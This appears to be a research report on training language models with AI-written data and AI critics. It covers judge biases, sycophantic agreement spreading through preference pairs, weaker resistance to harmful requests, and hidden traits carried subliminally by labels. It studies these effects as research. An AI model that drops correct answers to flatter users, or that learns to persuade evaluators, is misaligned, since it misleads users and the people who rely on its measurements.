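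The gain measured by GPT-4 was largest on UltraChat, where the finished student's win rate was 15 points lower with human judges than with GPT-4. On Evol-Instruct, human judges gave the student more wins than GPT-4 did. Each set contributed only about 90 comparisons, and people did not judge the student as it was before feedback training, so the size of the gain by human judgment is unknown.

Length correction is easier to apply. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual method, which fits a model of the judge's verdicts. In simplified form:

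$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a + b\,\Delta L + c_x$$

The term *a* is specific to the student, $c_x$ is specific to the prompt, and Δ*L* is the difference in length between the student's answer and the reference answer. Setting Δ*L* to zero gives the win rate expected at equal length. If a student's quality contributes 0.2 and its extra length 0.6, its raw win rate is 69% and its corrected win rate is 55%. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. However, it does not fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate moved between 23% and 29% when the researchers changed only the length they asked for.

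Gains after preference training can be large even with this correction, as they were for Pan, Cai and colleagues. But SFT on the same chosen answers did almost as well in their experiments, so little of the gain can be attributed to the feedback.

The older recipes do less well on tests with checkable answers. UltraLM's average on a set of knowledge and reading tests rose only from 63.3% to 64.3% after feedback. Feuer and colleagues ran SFT on Llama 3 8B with each of three datasets, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. The UltraChat row is close to Zephyr's recipe on a newer base model.

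| SFT data | Arena-Hard, AI judge | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The losses in world knowledge exceed the margin of error, while the changes in instruction following are all within it. An AI judge would have scored every row as an improvement. The judged gain was also smallest after UltraChat, the only one of the three datasets written entirely by GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback is effective because the teacher is weak.

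The Tülu 3 preference data raised its student's benchmark average, and many of those tests had checkable answers, so a loss of knowledge is not inevitable. The difference may lie in the prompts, the answers or the base model. An AI-judged gain can evidently come with either better or worse answers to factual and mathematical questions, and the win rate alone does not show which.

### The smallest convincing comparison

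Four students from one base model would be enough. Two imitate the weak teacher and two imitate the strong model. One student in each group then trains on the strong model's labels for pairs of that student's own answers. All four should draw on the same prompts and have the same budget for data and training. Using equal numbers of prompts would not guarantee equal budgets, because a label can cost more than a demonstration.

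The evaluator should come from a model family that supplied no demonstrations, labels or candidate answers. A second evaluator from another company would show how much the measured gain depends on the choice of evaluator. An unrelated evaluator may report a larger or smaller gain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an improved prompt gained 0.069 according to judges from the agent's own model family and 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8. Each evaluator should see every pair in both orders, since Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. The researchers should also report length-controlled win rates, add a test with checkable answers, and read a sample of the answers, because a student that has learned to persuade judges may persuade an unrelated one too.

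AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are too few to detect small effects reliably. In a direct comparison of two students, they give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Detecting a true win rate of 53% with the same probability takes about 2,200 prompts. Comparing all four students with each other on that many prompts, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, requires 26,400 judgments. At the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for single votes from Qwen-3-32B, that would cost about eight dollars per evaluator.

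## What else the student picks up from the models behind its data

A student can improve on every test its developers run and still pick up a habit those tests don't measure. The best-studied case is *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects to it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a large rise in this habit to preference pairs in which users almost never object to anything.

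### Giving up a correct answer

The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and replied to each answer with one of eleven objections. Some were mild ("Are you sure?") and others blunt ("That's wrong! Try again."), but none named another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of exchanges in which the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one. All 49 models and checkpoints first answered the 1,000 questions correctly, so gaps in knowledge cannot explain the differences in their rates.

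The main subject was the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B. Its rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Unlike the Think version, it had a critic for part of its preference data. In about 125,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B's answer was always labelled as better than Qwen3 0.6B's, following the delta learning recipe. In about 125,000 others, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each set of pairs separately.

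| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the pairs | 32% |
| DPO on the pairs GPT-4.1 judged | 21% |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 35% |
| DPO, Qwen3 0.6B preferred to Qwen3 32B | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers from all the pairs | 21% |

(The paper's detailed results give 38.1% for the fourth row.)

The two Qwen rows use the same models with the labels reversed, so the direction of the preference accounts for nearly all the difference between them. But reversing the labels also lowered the student's accuracy on MMLU from 58% to 39%, partly because the student had become too wordy to reach an answer within the length limit.

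SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones produced at least as much as DPO. The student was also far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B, which gave in only 13.6% of the time. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' student used more section headings than the answers in its training data.

### A gap in sycophancy or a gap in ability?

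The DPO loss suggests why a difference between two models could matter more than the level of either. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. The best way to guess which of two answers is the chosen one is to ask how much more likely each was to come from C than from R. The score that fits the labels best is therefore

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

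A habit raises this score if it is more common in C than in R, even if C rarely shows it, but adds nothing if both models show it equally often. Blank and colleagues measured the two models' sycophancy rates, $s_C$ and $s_R$, and used $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ to predict the student's rate. Across pairs of models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, this log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

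The formula concerns answers to the training prompts. It doesn't explain why a student would carry C's habits into a dispute about a multiple-choice question when the data contained almost no such disputes.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Six of the 16 pairs in the detailed results include Qwen3 0.6B, whose own rate of 0.6% is by far the lowest. Recalculating from the published rates without those six brings R² down to about 0.2. Some of the remaining pairs support the explanation and others contradict it:

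| Chosen model and its own rate | Rejected model and its own rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B, 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, 5.3% | Qwen3 4B, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, 6.7% | Qwen3 14B, 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its answers made the student more sycophantic, as the explanation predicts. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, but preferring the 14B model's answers doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. The student seems to have picked up something that comes with ability. One possibility is obedience, since several of the objections order the model to correct itself, and a model that follows instructions well may comply more readily. The study does not test this, so the response generators' difference in capability may also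 be a cause, alongside their difference in sycophancy.

### Pairs that look harmless

Blank and colleagues could not find the pairs responsible. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and both answers comply in all 11. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed a view the user had expressed. Individually, the labels discourage agreement with users who are wrong. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

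The team next tried a filter based on the model's internal activity. It compares the change in that activity between the SFT and DPO checkpoints with the difference between the two answers in each pair, and discards the pairs that match best. Earlier researchers had dropped 30,000 pairs this way and cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but the team dropped 60,000 with little effect on sycophancy.

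A possible reason is that each pair contributes a little. This would fit the results from random subsets of the Qwen pairs, where the student's rate was 14% after 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. A developer who wants to avoid the effect would do better to change the models that write the answers than to search for bad examples.

### How much the preference stage adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three other sycophancy tests on Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B and concluded that the preference stage is a secondary source of the behavior.

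| Test | Olmo 3 after SFT | Olmo 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Sparing the user's feelings when giving advice | 83.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The first row is closest to what Blank and colleagues measured, but Olmo 3's rise there is three points instead of nineteen. The form of the objection probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that could propose a different answer, some with arguments and citations. Blank and colleagues also tried objections that named a wrong answer, and Olmo 3 gave in to those 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The SFT model already yielded to almost any user who offered an alternative, and DPO made it yield more often to users who only expressed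 doubt.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophantic answers. SFT and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but Olmo 3 had seen about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that activated it most were all SFT datasets. Since other AI models wrote much of the SFT data, the teacher may be a larger source of sycophancy than anything in the preference stage.

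### The critic's part in the rise

The gap in these experiments is between two models that write responses. Blank and colleagues call both of them "teachers", but the student does not imitate them in the SFT stage. The half of Olmo 3's data that had no critic did more harm than the half with a strong critic. Tülu 3's official preference data, which GPT-4o judged, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had Qwen3 32B write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27.0%. A strong critic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to cause the rise.

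A critic can still produce such a contrast indirectly. If it tends to prefer the answers of the strongest models in a pool, those models write most of the chosen answers, and the student learns whatever distinguishes them from the rest. Blank and colleagues found that the student trained on GPT-4.1's labels fitted their correlation once they averaged the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and the rejected answers. Zephyr's mixed pool allows the same effect, but nobody appears to have measured what Zephyr learned this way.

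When the student writes both answers, the pair contains no contrast between models, however much stronger the critic is than the teacher. Only the critic's choices between the answers can then introduce a trait.

### Resistance to harmful requests

Mixing sources can also affect safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six small open models the same SFT and then ran DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only how they built the preference pairs. They tested each student on 100 harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were seriously harmful and, as a cruder test, counted the answers without a standard refusal phrase. The figures below are averages over the six students, calculated from the published results.

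| Preference pairs | Seriously harmful answers | Answers with no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| GPT-4o's answer always preferred to the student's | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's answer always preferred to the student's | 55% | 85% |

Other students trained with the same methods on general prompts showed almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

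Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. The evidence is weaker than it first appears in the table, because both the source of the answers and the method of choosing between them change from the top rows to the bottom rows. In the top two rows, a reward model chose the better answer. In the bottom two, a fixed rule always preferred the stronger model's answer. A stronger model's reply to a harmful request is not always the safer one, so this rule sometimes prefers the less safe answer. Of the two rows that used a reward model, the one with the student's own answers was eight points better on one measure and 18 points worse on the other. On both measures, always preferring the stronger model's answer did much worse than letting a reward model choose.

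The training curves suggest a shortcut like the ones Curci and colleagues found. A simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the students' almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within the first few steps, so the students had apparently learned to tell which model wrote an answer. In a similar setup with human-chosen answers in place of GPT-4o's, 51% of attacks succeeded. The rate stayed between 49% and 60% when the pairs were matched for length, formatting or relevance, so the shortcut was none of these obvious ones.

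When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 as both teacher and critic, they built their pairs in much the same way, so their students may have had a safety weakness that AlpacaEval could not detect.

### Values that come with ordinary demonstrations

A teacher can pass on its opinions through answers that have nothing to do with them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer survey questions the way one of two groups of Americans would, with the groups divided by party, education or religion. These models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, and small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students learned to imitate the answers. In every combination, students of the two opposed teachers differed on the survey questions in the same direction as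 their teachers.

A later preference stage may not remove such a leaning. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a model a political leaning through SFT and then trained it on opinions split evenly between the two parties. A second round of SFT brought the model back to the middle, but DPO left its leaning nearly unchanged. To neutralize a strong leaning, the DPO data had to contain a clear majority of opposing opinions. The preference pairs came from survey answers rather than an AI critic, but the result suggests that an even-handed critic would not cancel out a partisan teacher's leaning.

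Researchers call the most extreme form of this transfer *subliminal learning*. A model told to love cats writes only lists of numbers, and a student trained to imitate those lists begins to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that also read images. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the number-list version is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with and in 13% under an empty one, compared with 9% before training. Liu and colleagues' result may be less fragile, because their teachers gave real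 answers to real questions and their leanings reached students from other model families.

### Can a critic's labels carry a trait by themselves?

Labels can pass on values that developers intend, as in Constitutional AI, and visible preferences, such as one for longer answers. An unintended preference is harder to notice, and in principle even a slight one can change the student substantially. Suppose 5% of a student's answers flatter the user and are otherwise as good as the rest, and the critic picks the flattering answer in 55% of mixed pairs. Someone checking a hundred labels would be unlikely to notice that tilt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it gives flattering answers a reward that is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, about 7.4, which raises its share from 5% to 28%.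 Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested labels directly. An unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, served as the critic. The researchers calculated how much that instruction raised the critic's probability for each list, then marked the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. After training the student on these labels with DPO, they asked it to pick its favourite of five animals.

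| Critic's animal | Change in the student's preference, compared with a control | Change with the labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 points | −7.9 points |
| Lion | +9.5 points | −3.7 points |
| Panda | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |

For two of the animals, the labels passed the trait to the student, even though the student trained only on text it had written itself. But the method subtracted the neutral probabilities, which removes everything except the bias, and ordinary critics don't do this. When the researchers instead had the critic state which of two lists it preferred, the effect became weak and inconsistent. When the bias was only in the critic's instructions, the student of the cat-loving critic ended up liking cats less than a student trained on the reversed labels.

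In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the shared part of the critic's score. They used group relative policy optimization, a common method in which the student writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how their scores compare. The students had 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of numbers or nonsense words. The critic was usually a copy of the student with an added preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it gave that list.

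The preference reached the student in 17 of 46 settings. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. When Kim and Choi gave both critics in a comparison the same reward, the transfer disappeared, which shows that the difference between the critics' scores had caused it. They then tried critics that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had moved toward the critic's trait in four of twelve settings and away from it in two. The students' choices between descriptions of themselves shifted by at most one percentage point.

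Kim and Choi detected no transfer of a hidden preference from critics of a different model family than the student, or from 8B critics, even within the student's own family. The larger critics' scores did reflect the preference, but they favoured different lists, which did not move the student in the same direction. This suggests that a much stronger critic is less likely than a copy of the student to pass on a hidden preference. However, the tests covered only very small students and meaningless text, and they could have missed a small effect.

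Traits can pass between model families through ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) keeps only the pairs in existing preference data where a hidden instruction, such as one to cause suffering, would favour the chosen answer. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait in the model that had scored them and in four unrelated models. The labels were not new, so selection alone transferred the trait. Blank and colleagues found that the same selection method worked on an older Tulu dataset, but on the Qwen pairs it raised sycophancy by less than three points compared with random selection.

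A reward model can also inherit a bias. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judge models that were trained on GPT-4's labels and written comments and overrated GPT-4's own answers. (The "teacher" in that title is what this report calls the critic.) A student trained against such a judge can pick up GPT-4's preferences even if GPT-4 never scores its answers.

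No published experiment appears to have tested whether a student picks up real values from its critic under ordinary conditions. Such an experiment would need two critics with opposed political or moral views, everyday prompts, and pairs in which the student wrote both answers. Liu and colleagues' survey questions could measure the result. If each critic also judged students trained by two opposed teachers, the experiment would show whether a student ends up closer to the teacher it imitated or to the critic that judged it.
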